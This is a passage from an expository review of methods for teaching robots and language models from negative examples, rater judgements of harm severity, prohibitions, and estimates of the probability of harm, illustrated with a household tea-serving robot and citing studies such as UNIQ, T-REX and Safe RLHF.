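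Performance held up over a broad range of α, but the best value varied. Hoang and colleagues used 0.4 or 0.6 for 14 of the 18 datasets, and values from 0.2 to 0.8 overall. For the same hammering task, they used 0.2 with one set of bad examples and 0.6 with another. They also tried a modified formula that allows α to be 1 or more, which generally did poorly. Researchers with a simulator can compare settings by their true scores, but a family has no such score for its tea robot.

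None of the "bad" trajectories violated a value. In the walking and running tasks they showed random or mediocre movement, and in four of the robot-hand datasets they were recordings of people trying to do the task. The bad examples also came from the same source as most of the unlabelled data, so the program could use them to tell which part of that data to discount. This is useful for learning a skill, but it is weak evidence about learning from someone who drives well and ignores the sleeping child. The estimate that two to five bad examples help as much as one good one may not apply to that case at all.

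### Learning with no good examples

If avoiding bad examples leaves almost every other behaviour open, a learner without good examples needs something else to constrain it. *UNIQ* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) uses unlabelled recordings for this. It learns a reward function that scores undesired behaviour low and other behaviour high, which amounts to maximising a statistical distance from the undesired policy.

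There are usually few undesired recordings, so UNIQ estimates how much more common each step is in them than in the unlabelled set. It then trains on the unlabelled steps, adjusted by that ratio. The final policy clones unlabelled steps, giving more weight to those that score higher under the learned reward. It therefore has no example to copy of an action that nobody recorded, even if that action is very unlike the undesired behaviour.

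Hoang and colleagues tested UNIQ on four simulated navigation tasks, each with three mixtures of safe and undesired recordings. A recording counted as undesired if its total safety cost exceeded a limit, which is more like breaking a rule than clumsy movement is. UNIQ had the lowest cost in all 12 comparisons, but it often did much less of the task. On one task that involves pressing buttons, its cost was 12.2, compared with 92.9 for plain cloning, but its return (the reward for doing the task) was 8.8, compared with 25.9. On a similar task with a simulated car, the return fell from 14.1 to 2.3.

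Some of that loss was necessary for safety, because the undesired recordings in the button tasks earned much more than the safe ones. In a simpler task, where the robot travels to a goal, the safe and undesired recordings earned similar returns, yet in one mixture UNIQ's return was 20.7, compared with 26.8 for cloning. This gap looks more like over-avoidance, where a learner avoids acceptable actions because they resemble bad ones. UNIQ pushes the policy away from whole undesired trajectories, which Hoang and colleagues acknowledge may contain good actions.

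Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, use a more explicit anchor. Their learner maximises

w × (average log-probability of accepted actions) − (1 − w) × (average log-probability of rejected actions) − c × (divergence of the reference policy from the learner).

The reference policy is typically an earlier version of the learner. The weight is split between accepted and rejected examples according to w, and c sets how strongly the learner is anchored to the reference policy. Since w can be 0, the method can learn from rejected examples alone.

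It needs the anchor because a logarithm has no lower limit. Reducing the probability of a rejected action from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 improves the score as much as reducing it from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, so the score keeps improving however far the learner lowers the probability. The rejections also don't determine which other actions should become more likely instead.

Suppose the reference policy passes the bed half the time, goes round it 40 per cent of the time, and waits in the kitchen on the remaining 10 per cent. Every rejected example passes the bed, and there are no accepted ones. The best policy is then

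(c × reference probability − rejected probability) ÷ (c − 1),

provided that no action's result is negative. With c at 4, the robot still passes the bed on one trip in three. With c at 2, it never does, and it goes round 80 per cent of the time and waits 20 per cent. If c is 1.5, the result for passing the bed is negative, which means that the score can keep rising without limit as the learner pushes that probability towards zero. In a neural network, such endless pushing can spoil the other actions too.

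The formula is SafeDICE's subtraction in another form, with 1/c as the share of bad behaviour. Whenever the formula applies, going round remains four times as likely as waiting, as in the reference policy. The rejections remove an option, and the reference policy determines what replaces it. If the reference policy had mostly poured tea into the fish tank when it wasn't passing the bed, the robot would now mostly pour tea into the fish tank.

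Abdolmaleki and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated control tasks. Learning from rejections alone could quickly collapse without the anchor and worked well only when c was above 1, while c made little difference when learning from accepted actions alone.

They also used 140,000 recorded attempts at a robot stacking task, with accept or reject labels on the steps in the first 40,000. Cloning everything earned an average reward of 24. Adding the accepted steps raised it to 26, adding the rejected ones instead raised it to 77, and adding both raised it to 93. The rejections helped so much because the recordings contained many bad attempts that cloning would otherwise copy. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say they built the dataset to make the effect strong. A program supplied the labels by estimating whether each action was better than average, so the rejections again measured skill.

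### Whose examples deserve trust?

So far, every bad example has counted the same. But the parent and an inattentive guest may both record trips, and a learner could reasonably rely more on one than on the other. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, estimate this from the recordings. They give each person their own β, the reliability of their choices, and a bias, the difference between the reward that person pursues and the one everybody shares. The shared reward weights then move in the direction of

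the sum over people of β × (recorded feature average − predicted feature average).

A person with a β of 2 therefore has four times the influence of someone with a β of 0.5 whose recordings differ from the prediction by the same amount. Beliaev and Pedarsani show that standard IRL can only match the average demonstrator because it treats everyone alike. On a simulated grid, their method did 30.3 per cent better than standard IRL on average, with clear gains when people were consistent but biased.

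A high β means that someone is consistent, not necessarily right. The lodger who passes the bed on every trip is very consistent, and only the bias term can keep that habit out of the shared reward. The data don't determine how much behaviour to attribute to bias and how much to the shared reward, so the method can't guarantee that it finds the true reward. It could even explain the recordings with a separate bias for each person and no shared values, which is why Beliaev and Pedarsani penalise large biases. β also can't fall below zero, so the method can only ignore the worst demonstrator, not use them as an example of what to avoid.

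*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separates good steps from bad ones more directly. It assumes that everyone mixes the same good policy with the same bad one, in different proportions. Its program learns to predict who performed each step, uses those predictions to estimate which steps are good, and then updates each person's share of good steps. It repeats this until it has a score for every step and a reliability for every person.

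Without labels, the program can swap good and bad, so that a person whose steps are 90 per cent good appears to be 10 per cent good. Pan and colleagues therefore ask an expert to check a few steps, and they reverse all the program's ratings if most of the expert's answers disagree with them. They used five checks in their main tests, but a single check worked about as well.

The estimates were almost perfect when the six simulated demonstrators ranged from 10 to 90 per cent good. When all six were between 5 and 15 per cent good, the program had little contrast to learn from, and only 43 to 79 per cent of the steps it initially marked as good were good, depending on the task. Further training, in which the program also practised the task, raised this to between 88 and almost 100 per cent. However, Pan and colleagues set the program to select the correct overall share of good steps, and a household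 wouldn't know that share.

Reliability can also vary within one person's recordings. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (2026) describes weighting whole trajectories, segments, or single pairs of situation and action. With weights on single pairs, the robot could learn careful steering from the lodger's walk through the hall and ignore what happened beside the bed.

### Four reasons to raise a weight

People may want a bad example to count for more because it is rare, reliable, informative or severe. A single number such as α does not distinguish between these reasons, although each calls for a different change to the learner.

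The rarity of bad examples matters when a program pools all its recordings. Five bad trips among 995 good ones would have little influence, and counting each bad trip 199 times would give the two groups equal weight. ContraDICE doesn't need this correction because it compares distributions, so α means the same thing with five bad trips as with 500. But neither approach adds information, so if one of the five trips happened to involve a red cup, red cups would still appear in a fifth of the recorded bad behaviour.

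In simple cases, probability theory gives an exact way to weight verdicts by reliability. Suppose the parent's verdicts are right 95 per cent of the time and a guest's 60 per cent, with errors equally likely in both directions. If all the verdicts are independent, each should be weighted in proportion to the logarithm of its odds of being right. The parent's weight is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, and the guest's is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, so one verdict from the parent counts as much as about seven from guests like this one. Verdicts from a person who is right half the time should have no weight, and those from a person who is usually wrong should count as evidence for the opposite verdict.

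An example is informative if it changes the learner's beliefs, and that depends on what the learner already knows. Suppose a robot is 97 per cent sure that a parent objects to spilling and 50 per cent sure that the parent objects to passing close to the child. If a condemnation is 19 times as likely when the objection exists as when it doesn't, it would raise the robot's confidence to 99.8 per cent for spilling and 95 per cent for closeness. Both verdicts are equally reliable, but the robot learns far more from the second. Bayes' rule already accounts for this, so giving the second verdict extra weight would count the same evidence twice. The difference is still a good reason for the robot to ask about closeness next.

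Severity is the worst reason to raise an example's weight, though it is the most tempting. Suppose the robot scalds the child once, and an engineer makes that condemnation count 100 times. In the threshold model with β at 1, it becomes implausible that the trip fell only three points below what the parent would accept, because the probability of 100 condemnations in a row would then be under 1 per cent. But those condemnations would be almost certain whether the shortfall was ten points or 5,000. The extra weight makes the robot more certain that the trip was unacceptable without showing it how much worse a scald is than a spill. The size of the penalty in the cost function has to represent that difference.

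## How should strong disapproval be read as severity?

The intensity of disapproval (how strongly a person expresses it) differs from the severity of a harm (how bad the harm is if it occurs). A learner needs evidence of severity to set the size of a penalty. The strength of people's reactions is the obvious evidence to use, but people also react strongly for many reasons other than severity.

Suppose the robot drips a spoonful of tea on the carpet on five occasions, and someone shouts at it each time. The first time, a parent shouts because they saw it happen and are certain whose fault it was. The second time, the same parent shouts from surprise, because the robot had gone a month without a drip. The third shout follows three other drips that morning. The fourth comes from an uncle who shouts at everyone, and the fifth from a guest who had already complained quietly and got no response.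 The harm is the same every time, but a nurse in the family might report a scald, which is worse, in a level voice.

### What each kind of answer can show

Instead of interpreting a shout, a learner can ask people for a judgement. What it may conclude depends on the form of the answer.

| Answer | Example | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | "That trip was unacceptable" | Which side of the person's threshold the trip is on | How far past the threshold it is |
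| Ranking | "The scald was worse than the stain" | The order of the incidents | The size of the gap, and whether either was acceptable |
| Graded category | "Moderate harm" | Order between grades | Differences within a grade, and how far apart the grades are |
| Numerical rating | "8 out of 10" | Relative gaps, if the person uses the scale evenly | Where zero lies and what a point is worth |

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* presents T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), an early success in learning from rankings. T-REX looks for a reward function that gives each demonstration a higher total reward than those ranked below it, using the same pairwise formula as OSIL. The demonstrations can all be poor, because T-REX learns what makes some better than others.

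T-REX's designers tested it on eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations per game from a partly trained program. When the demonstrations were ranked by their true game scores, T-REX outscored the best demonstration in seven games. In Breakout it averaged 221 points, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. When the designers asked people to compare videos instead, 63 to 88 per cent of the pairwise rankings were correct, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five games.

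A ranking was enough here because the program only had to play better, but a ranking doesn't show how much worse one outcome is than another. Rewards of 0, −5 and −10 rank a clean trip, a stain and a scald in the same order as rewards of 0, −5 and −5,000. T-REX treats the scale of the learned reward as arbitrary, and in the Atari tests each predicted reward was passed through a function that maps it to a value between 0 and 1. That function turns −5 into 0.007 and −5,000 into zero, which is harmless in Breakout but would nearly erase the difference between a stain and a scald.

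*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) explains that when each action's outcome is certain, a learner can choose the best action just by ranking the outcomes. To choose between an action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and one that is reliably mediocre, the learner also needs to know how much worse the catastrophe is than the other outcomes.

Inconsistent answers can reveal small gaps in severity but not large ones, as with the parent's detours. People will say a scald is worse than a stain every time, whether the gap is 20 points or 5,000.

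A parent could also rank the gaps themselves, saying whether the gap between a drip and a stain is bigger or smaller than the gap between a stain and a woken child. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses judgements about which of two preferences is stronger, instead of asking for a number. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, enough of these rankings determine the whole scale except for its zero point and unit.

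Their own method can infer the strength of a preference from how quickly people answer, since faster answers often indicate stronger preferences. Because some people answer quickly whatever their preferences, it compares response times only within groups, such as one person's answers. In simulations, it predicted choices as accurately as a standard method while using only 61 to 83 per cent as much data. The same precaution would help with shouting, because the uncle's shouts are informative only when compared with his other shouts.

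### Correcting for how people use a scale

Numerical ratings appear to provide distances directly, but people use scales differently. A simple model of this is

rating = rater's offset + rater's spread × severity + noise

The offset is where the person's ratings start, and the spread is how many points they add for each unit of severity. Suppose a parent and a grandparent rate the same three incidents out of 10.

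| Incident | Severity | Parent | Grandparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drip on the kitchen floor | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Stain on the carpet | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Woken child | 2 | 8 | 9 |

Without noise, the parent's offset is 2 and spread is 3, while the grandparent's are 7 and 1. They agree completely about relative severity, since both place the stain halfway between the other two. But if the robot pools raw scores, the grandparent's mildest complaint, the drip (7), counts as worse than the parent's middle one, the stain (5). A robot that hears about the drip only from the grandparent and about the stain only from the parent will prioritize protecting the kitchen floor over protecting the carpet.

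The robot can correct this by subtracting each person's offset and dividing by their spread. To estimate these, it needs at least two incidents that both people have rated, and more if the ratings are noisy. A common shortcut is to standardise the ratings by subtracting each person's average and dividing by their standard deviation. This works in the table, where both sets of ratings become −1, 0 and 1, but it goes wrong if people see different incidents. If the grandparent sees only a stain, a woken child and something one unit worse, their ratings of 8, 9 and 10 also become −1, 0 and 1, and the robot will treat the grandparent's stain as equal to the parent's drip.

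Rating scales also have a maximum, here 10. Without it, the parent would rate an incident of severity 3 at 11 and a scald of severity 50 at 152. Instead both get a 10, so the ratings are least informative about the worst harms.

Even perfect ratings don't determine the zero point or unit of severity. The three incidents could have severities of 10, 30 and 50 instead of 0, 1 and 2. The parent's offset would then be 0.5 and their spread 0.15, the grandparent's offset would be 6.5 and their spread 0.05, and every rating would be the same. The ratings therefore give no basis for calling one incident "twice as bad" as another.

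To use severity in a decision, the robot must anchor it to known penalties. Suppose the parent would accept a detour of at most 10 steps to prevent a drip and 30 to prevent a stain. If each step carries a penalty of one point, those two answers fix the severity scale's origin and unit, and the ratings then imply a penalty of 50 for waking the child. Extending the line to a scald would be much riskier, because people's ratings may not rise evenly over such a range. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi et al., 2025) cites research showing that people's ratings often don't fit models with a simple offset and spread.

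### Severity labels for language models

The largest efforts to record severity concern language models' answers. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) released 265,000 question-and-answer pairs with safety labels and three levels of severity. Minor harm has a slight effect that individuals can handle themselves. Moderate harm requires a government or professional agency to intervene, and severe harm requires national or international resources.

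These definitions give annotators a firmer basis than feeling, but the levels are broad. Moderate harm includes both advice on bribing an official and violence that kills someone. A learner that scored the levels 1, 2 and 3 would treat those two as equally severe, and three minor insults as equivalent to one terrorist attack. The annotation guidelines account for part of this problem by requiring annotators to rank the safety of two answers even when both have the same level.

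Ji and colleagues report agreement of 82 to 88 per cent among crowdworkers, quality controllers, managers, researchers and the language model GPT-4. These figures aren't specific to severity, and they may overstate how often people would agree independently, since annotators saw GPT-4's suggested labels and analysis before deciding. A classifier trained on the labels identified 85 per cent of moderate cases, 64 per cent of severe cases and 47 per cent of minor cases. *CourtGuard* (2026), which re-examined the dataset under different rules, found that labels changed mainly in borderline cases, where an answer gave neutral facts that could still help someone do harm.

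In more recent datasets, language models often supply the ratings. *MME-Safety* (2026) has GPT-4o rate on a scale from 0 to 10 with described ranges: 1 to 3 for minor, reversible harm, 4 to 6 for irreversible harm that isn't lethal, and 7 to 10 for lethal or catastrophic harm. Descriptions like these should reduce differences in offset, but one death and a catastrophe still fall within three points of each other.

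In *CAPSafe* (2026), a safety test for robots and similar systems, two language models rated hazards from 1 to 10, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.94. The parent and grandparent above would have a rank correlation of 1, so a high value doesn't show that the scores are comparable. Human judges compared 30 pairs of hazards from different severity levels and agreed with the models' order in 93.3 per cent of cases, which is good evidence for the order but little evidence of how far apart the hazards are in severity.

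Grades can show differences that a yes-or-no label hides. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) used human labels on a four-step scale to compare requests with language models' answers. The answer was less harmful than the request in 61 per cent of cases, equally harmful in 36 per cent and more harmful in 3 per cent. A count of harmful answers would miss most of these changes.

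### Giving harm its own score

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separate harm from usefulness before training begins. Annotators label each answer as harmful or harmless, then rank pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for safety. One program learns a reward function from the helpfulness rankings, and another learns a cost function C from the safety data by minimising

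loss = −log σ(C(worse) − C(better)) − log σ(s₁ × C(worse)) − log σ(s₂ × C(better))

Here σ(x) is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−x)), and each s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. The first term orders the two answers, and the other two push the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless ones below it. The labels therefore set the rating model's origin, which rankings alone can't do, but its unit still depends on how consistently the annotators choose.

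Asking about helpfulness and safety separately made annotators agree more often. They agreed on 69.0 per cent of helpfulness judgements and 66.5 per cent of safety judgements, compared with 61.7 per cent when they had to combine both into one preference. These rates are still modest, since two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time.

Dai and colleagues then trained the language model for the highest reward subject to a limit on average cost, with a penalty weight that rises when cost exceeds the limit. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on their test questions fell from 53.1 to 2.5 per cent. They also tried subtracting the cost with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved performance on one aim but worsened it on the other, and the moderate ones still did worse than the adjustable weight. Replacing the cost function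 with the raw output of a harmful-or-harmless classifier reduced harm much less. These comparisons suggest that the ranking of answers within each class adds useful information, though they rely on GPT-4's judgments.

Ji and colleagues train the PKU-SafeRLHF cost function on the two-way labels, not the severity levels. Its scores still rose steadily as human judges graded answers as less safe, and its zero point matched the judges' boundary between safe and unsafe. The cost function therefore learned a sensible order without being trained on severity levels, but these results don't show whether it learned how much worse the worst answers are.

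Preference-strength margins try to teach distance explicitly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the version that Meta used for its Llama 2 models:

loss = −log σ(reward of the chosen answer − reward of the rejected answer − m)

If a rater gives the chosen answer 5 and the rejected one 2, the margin m can be 3. When the rewards also differ by 3, the loss is 0.69, compared with 0.05 without the margin, so training continues to widen the gap between the rewards. However, the margin also depends on how widely each rater spreads their scores. For the drip and the woken child, the parent's ratings would give a margin of 6 and the grandparent's a margin of 2, although they agree about both incidents. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it found that the improvements diminished after scaling.

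Training data that include differences in severity may help more than a margin. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a model trained to order answers by how badly they violate a set of guidelines. The model ordered pairs far more accurately than the alternatives, and removing parts of the method showed that most of the gain came from the added severity data. Most of the test pairs came from the same procedure as the training pairs, so the result is weaker evidence of how people would order new cases.

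### What psychologists have found about condemnation

All these methods assume that people's judgements follow severity at least roughly. *Reluctance to Downplay* (Geiser, Silver and Small, 2025) shows that this assumption can be unreliable. In one experiment, 593 people saw pairs of crimes side by side, most of which differed in the number of victims or targets, such as killing one person versus killing three. People answered "equally wrong" 77 per cent of the time when asked which crime was more wrong, but chose equal punishment only 35 per cent of the time when asked which deserved more punishment. Some who answered "equally wrong" may have meant that both crimes broke the same rule, which is a reasonable use of "wrong" but a poor measure of severity.

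The wording of the question also affected the answers. When Geiser and colleagues asked which crime deserved less punishment, the share choosing equal punishment rose to 60 per cent. In another experiment, people set prison sentences for two crimes in turn. Those who saw the lesser crime first gave both the same sentence 23 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for those who saw the worse one first.

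Geiser and colleagues argue that people don't want to seem to downplay a wrong. This fits the results, because the effect was largest for crimes such as school shootings and sexual assault, and almost absent for bar fights and dented cars. A family that has just dealt with a scald may therefore condemn a stain nearly as harshly, so it would be better to ask about the stain first. That order can still bias the answers. In a further experiment, people punished the worse of two offenders slightly more after judging the milder one first.

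How much people punish an act depends more on the actual harm than how wrong they judge it to be. In *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction*, ratings of wrongness were the least sensitive to the outcome, while punishment depended on it whether people saw one version of events or several. Punishment is therefore the better guide to severity, though other things affect it too. *The behavioral and neural basis of empathic blame* reports that people who tried to share a victim's pain punished accidental harm more, without judging it more wrong. In *The Relationship Between Judgments of Evil and Punishment Judgments*, Wheat and Goodwin (2025) found that seeing an act as evil predicted harsher punishment even after they accounted for wrongness, blame and character. These studies concern human offenders, and people may judge a robot's mistakes differently.

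Asking people about compensation may be more practical. In *Why we don't always punish*, both punishment and compensation rose with how morally severe people thought a crime was. People can also give compensation as an amount of money, which a learner could compare with the price of a carpet.

Differences between groups are harder to handle, because they may reflect either how people use a scale or what they value. Mishra and colleagues studied how people of different ethnicities, ages and genders rated AI-generated images on a scale from 0 to 4. They checked whether images with higher scores were more likely to be unsafe, and whether the scores separated unsafe images from safe ones.

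When raters were compared with trained experts who followed written guidelines, groups of Latinx and East Asian raters did worst on the first test but about as well as others on the second. When raters were compared with the rest of the crowd, groups of Black raters did worst on both tests, which had not happened in the comparison with experts. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd's collective judgement may miss harms that historically marginalised groups perceive. They warn against using low scores on these tests to exclude anyone.

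Before correcting anyone's ratings, a learner can check whether people rank the incidents in the same order. Adjusting the offset and a positive spread can never reverse the order of two incidents. If the parent consistently rates a woken child as worse than a stain and the grandparent consistently rates the stain as worse, they disagree about values, and rescaling their ratings would hide that.

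### When should a harm be forbidden outright?

Enough convenience can outweigh a penalty of any size. If scalding the child loses 5,000 points and each step loses one, a policy that saves 10 steps on each of 600 trips and causes one scald comes out 1,000 points ahead. Raising the penalty to 50,000 only increases the number of trips needed to outweigh it.

A prohibition removes this trade-off. It also requires less information, since people only have to recognise the forbidden conduct, not decide how many steps a scald is worth. This helps with the worst harms, where ratings hit the top of the scale and rankings are unanimous.

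Methods often weaken prohibitions into limits on an average. Dai and colleagues first aim for a cost of zero or less for every answer, then limit only the average cost because the stricter condition is difficult to guarantee in training. If nine harmless answers have a cost of −2 each and one dangerous answer has a cost of +10, the average is −0.8, which meets a limit of zero despite the dangerous answer. Dai and colleagues include an adjustable number that tightens the limit, but harmless answers can still offset dangerous ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Dai and colleagues' method gives no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet even the average limit. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) instead counts an answer as safe only if its own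 cost is zero or less.

OpenAI combined a graded penalty with something like a ban when it trained GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) multiply a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. Borderline, minor violations get intermediate safety scores, and "severe or definitive" ones get zero, so no amount of helpfulness can compensate for them. In a controlled comparison, human reviewers rated a third fewer answers as clearly unsafe from a model trained this way than from one trained simply to refuse.

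This score mixes severity with certainty, since a violation can get zero for being either severe or unmistakable. The score also can't go below zero, so the most dangerous answer gets the same score as a completely useless one. In most cases the model can score higher than both by refusing, explaining why, and offering alternatives, which gets some credit for helpfulness.

A hard prohibition makes most sense when the people affected wouldn't accept the harm for any realistic benefit, the learner can reliably recognise the forbidden conduct, and the learner always has a permitted alternative, such as stopping. Carrying hot tea over a sleeping child meets these conditions, but staining a carpet doesn't, because most families would accept a stain if the robot had to cause one to get out of a child's way.

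A robot needs to know how severe a harm is even when that harm is forbidden. If someone bumps a robot holding a cup of hot tea beside a child's bed and the cup starts to tip, the robot may have to choose between spilling the tea on the child's blanket and on the child's face. Both break the rule, so a robot that knows only the rule has no reason to choose the blanket.

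## How should the likelihood and the harm of a bad action be modelled?

Severity measures how bad a scald would be, but on most trips past the sleeping child nobody gets hurt. The robot therefore also needs a probability to decide how hard to avoid such trips. Two probabilities matter here, and they are easy to confuse. The first is the chance that an action leads to harm if someone takes it. The second is the chance that a person or the robot takes the action at all.

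A robot choosing its next move needs to know how likely each action is to cause harm, but not how often the action occurs. How often the lodger hurries past the bed doesn't matter when the robot is at the living-room door. An engineer deciding which fault to fix first needs both probabilities. Suppose juggling cups injures someone one time in five, but the robot juggles on only one trip in 10,000. Rushing injures someone one time in 50, and the robot rushes on one trip in ten. Over 10,000 trips, juggling should cause 0.2 injuries and rushing should cause 20, so the engineer should fix the rushing first. But the robot should never juggle to avoid rushing, because juggling is ten times as likely to injure someone.

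*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the harm from misuse of AI using three separate quantities: how often people attempt an attack, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage each success does. The EU's AI Act is vaguer, defining risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out that the verdict can reverse depending on whether probability is measured per interaction or per year. A one-in-a-million chance of harm per conversation sounds negligible, but a system that holds ten million conversations a year would cause about ten harms in that time.

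### Why outcomes can hide the worse action

An action's expected harm is the severity of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over outcomes:

expected harm of an action = Σ P(outcome | action) × severity of the outcome

Suppose rushing past the child has a 2 per cent chance of causing an injury with a severity of 100, and overfilling the cup has a 90 per cent chance of causing a spill with a severity of 1. If nothing else can go wrong, the expected harm is 0.02 × 100 = 2 for rushing and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for overfilling. Rushing is more than twice as bad, even though it causes no harm 98 per cent of the time.

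A family that marks a trip as bad only when something goes wrong will probably teach the robot that overfilling is worse than rushing. Ten recordings of rushing have about an 82 per cent chance (0.98¹⁰) of containing no injury, while ten recordings of overfilling contain nine spills on average. The family would need 149 recordings of rushing for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one injury. Ten recordings without an injury are also weak evidence of safety, since an action that injured the child 26 per cent of the time would still produce them about one time in 20.

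It therefore makes sense to learn the likelihood and the harm from different sources. People can judge how bad an injury would be, but their few dozen trips are a poor guide to how often one happens, and accident records or physical tests may be better. Keeping the two separate also helps when circumstances change. If the family buys a lidded cup that cuts the chance of injury to a tenth of what it was, the robot can lower the expected harm of rushing from 2 to 0.2, but only if it has stored both numbers and not just their product.

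Developers of language models have a similar problem on a larger scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Its method finds the queries most likely to draw out a harmful answer, measures how that likelihood grows with the number of queries, and extends the trend. When it used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such forecasts are useful for spotting danger but may be too rough for comparing actions. A tenfold error either way could put the expected harm of rushing anywhere from 0.2 to 20, and at 0.2 rushing would look safer than overfilling.

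### Correcting for recordings that somebody chose

Staged recordings instead overstate the probability of harm. Suppose rushing causes an injury on one trip in 50, but a parent who uses a doll to show the danger stages 50 trips in which the doll gets hurt and 50 in which it doesn't. A robot that counts outcomes will conclude that rushing causes an injury half the time and put its expected harm at 50 instead of 2.

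If the robot knows the real injury rate from another source, it can correct this by giving each recording the weight

real share of its outcome ÷ share of that outcome in the recordings.

Each staged injury then counts 0.02 ÷ 0.5 = 0.04 times, and each clean trip 0.98 ÷ 0.5 = 1.96 times. The recordings can still show which circumstances are dangerous. Suppose there is a toy on the floor in 80 per cent of the staged injuries and 20 per cent of the clean trips. In the raw data, rushing past a toy leads to injury 80 per cent of the time, and rushing across a clear floor 20 per cent of the time. After the correction, the figures are 7.5 and 0.5 per cent. Counting rare bad trips several times during training, so that the good ones don't outweigh them, inflates the learned probabilities just as staging does, and the same weights correct it.

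The correction assumes that the parent changed only the number of injuries and that the staged injuries resemble real ones. If the parent added the toy because it made the accident easier to film, reweighting won't remove the false association.

The same reasoning applies to how often people ask a language model for something dangerous. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) propose multiplying the share of test requests in a category that a model fails to refuse by that category's share of real requests. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8 per cent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of those involving hate or toxicity. These categories made up about 0.05 and 0.14 per cent of requests in a set of real conversations. By this estimate, the model would answer about 1 self-harm request and 7 hateful ones in every 100,000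 requests of all kinds. The estimated exposure is about six times as high for hate or toxicity as for self-harm, although the failure rate is only about twice as high.

This is still only a frequency, so it doesn't account for severity. One answer that helps someone harm themselves may be worse than several hateful ones. Most tests leave out severity too. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 166 relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, and only 36 distinguished levels of severity.

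### Judging a decision by its result

Suppose the lodger rushes past the child on Monday and nothing happens, then does the same on Tuesday and burns the child. The family may condemn only Tuesday's trip, although the lodger took the same risk both times. Psychologists call this outcome bias.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated part of Baron and Hershey's 1988 study of the bias, with 692 participants instead of 20. All participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition whose pain could be relieved by an operation. The operation would also add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. Some participants then read that the operation succeeded and others that it failed, and all rated the decision to operate from −3 to 3. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure.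 Failure lowered the rating more when the physician had made the decision than when the patient had.

Most participants thought the outcome should count, so many of them may have been applying a standard they endorsed. But the 44 who thought it should not also gave higher ratings after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). The study used a single scenario, though *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context* found the bias in all four of its dilemmas about parents' decisions.

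It is sometimes right to take outcomes into account. The participants knew that the risk was 8 per cent, so they learned nothing new about it from one death, but a robot that doesn't know the risk should learn from an accident. If it thinks rushing is equally likely to carry a 2 per cent or a 20 per cent risk of injury, one injury makes the higher figure ten times as likely as the lower one. The robot should use this evidence to update its estimate of the probability. If it also treats Tuesday's trip as a worse choice than Monday's, it counts the accident twice.

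One remedy is to stop the video before the ending and ask whether the person should have taken the risk. Aiyer and colleagues cite a finding by Sezer and colleagues that drawing attention to the decision-maker's intentions reduced outcome bias.

The relevant risk also depends on what someone could have known. If the child was hidden under a blanket, the lodger may deserve no blame. The recording may still be a useful negative demonstration for a robot whose sensors can detect a child under a blanket, because a robot that did the same thing would have evidence of the risk.

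### Harm compared with what?

Measuring harm can require comparing an outcome with what would have happened otherwise, which the discussion so far has not done. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates this with a medical example. Half the patients with a certain disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Both treatments have an 80 per cent survival rate, but doctors prefer Treatment 1 because Treatment 2 kills some people who would have recovered without treatment.

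Richens and colleagues therefore compare each outcome with what would have happened under a default action, such as giving no treatment:

harm = average of max(0, value of the default outcome − value of the actual outcome)

Treatment 1 never leaves anyone worse off than no treatment, so it harms nobody. Treatment 2 kills 20 per cent of patients, and half of them would have lived without it, so it harms 10 per cent. An agent can then maximise the expected value of the outcome minus λ times the expected harm, where λ sets how averse the agent is to causing harm.

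They also prove a result about reward functions that score only the situation, the action and the outcome, as most learned ones do. Under mild conditions, for any such function there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which maximising the score leads to needlessly harmful actions, even if the learner retrains. This includes rewards learned from people who carefully penalised harm in the original setting. The proof doesn't show that such a change is likely, and it relies on this particular definition of harm.

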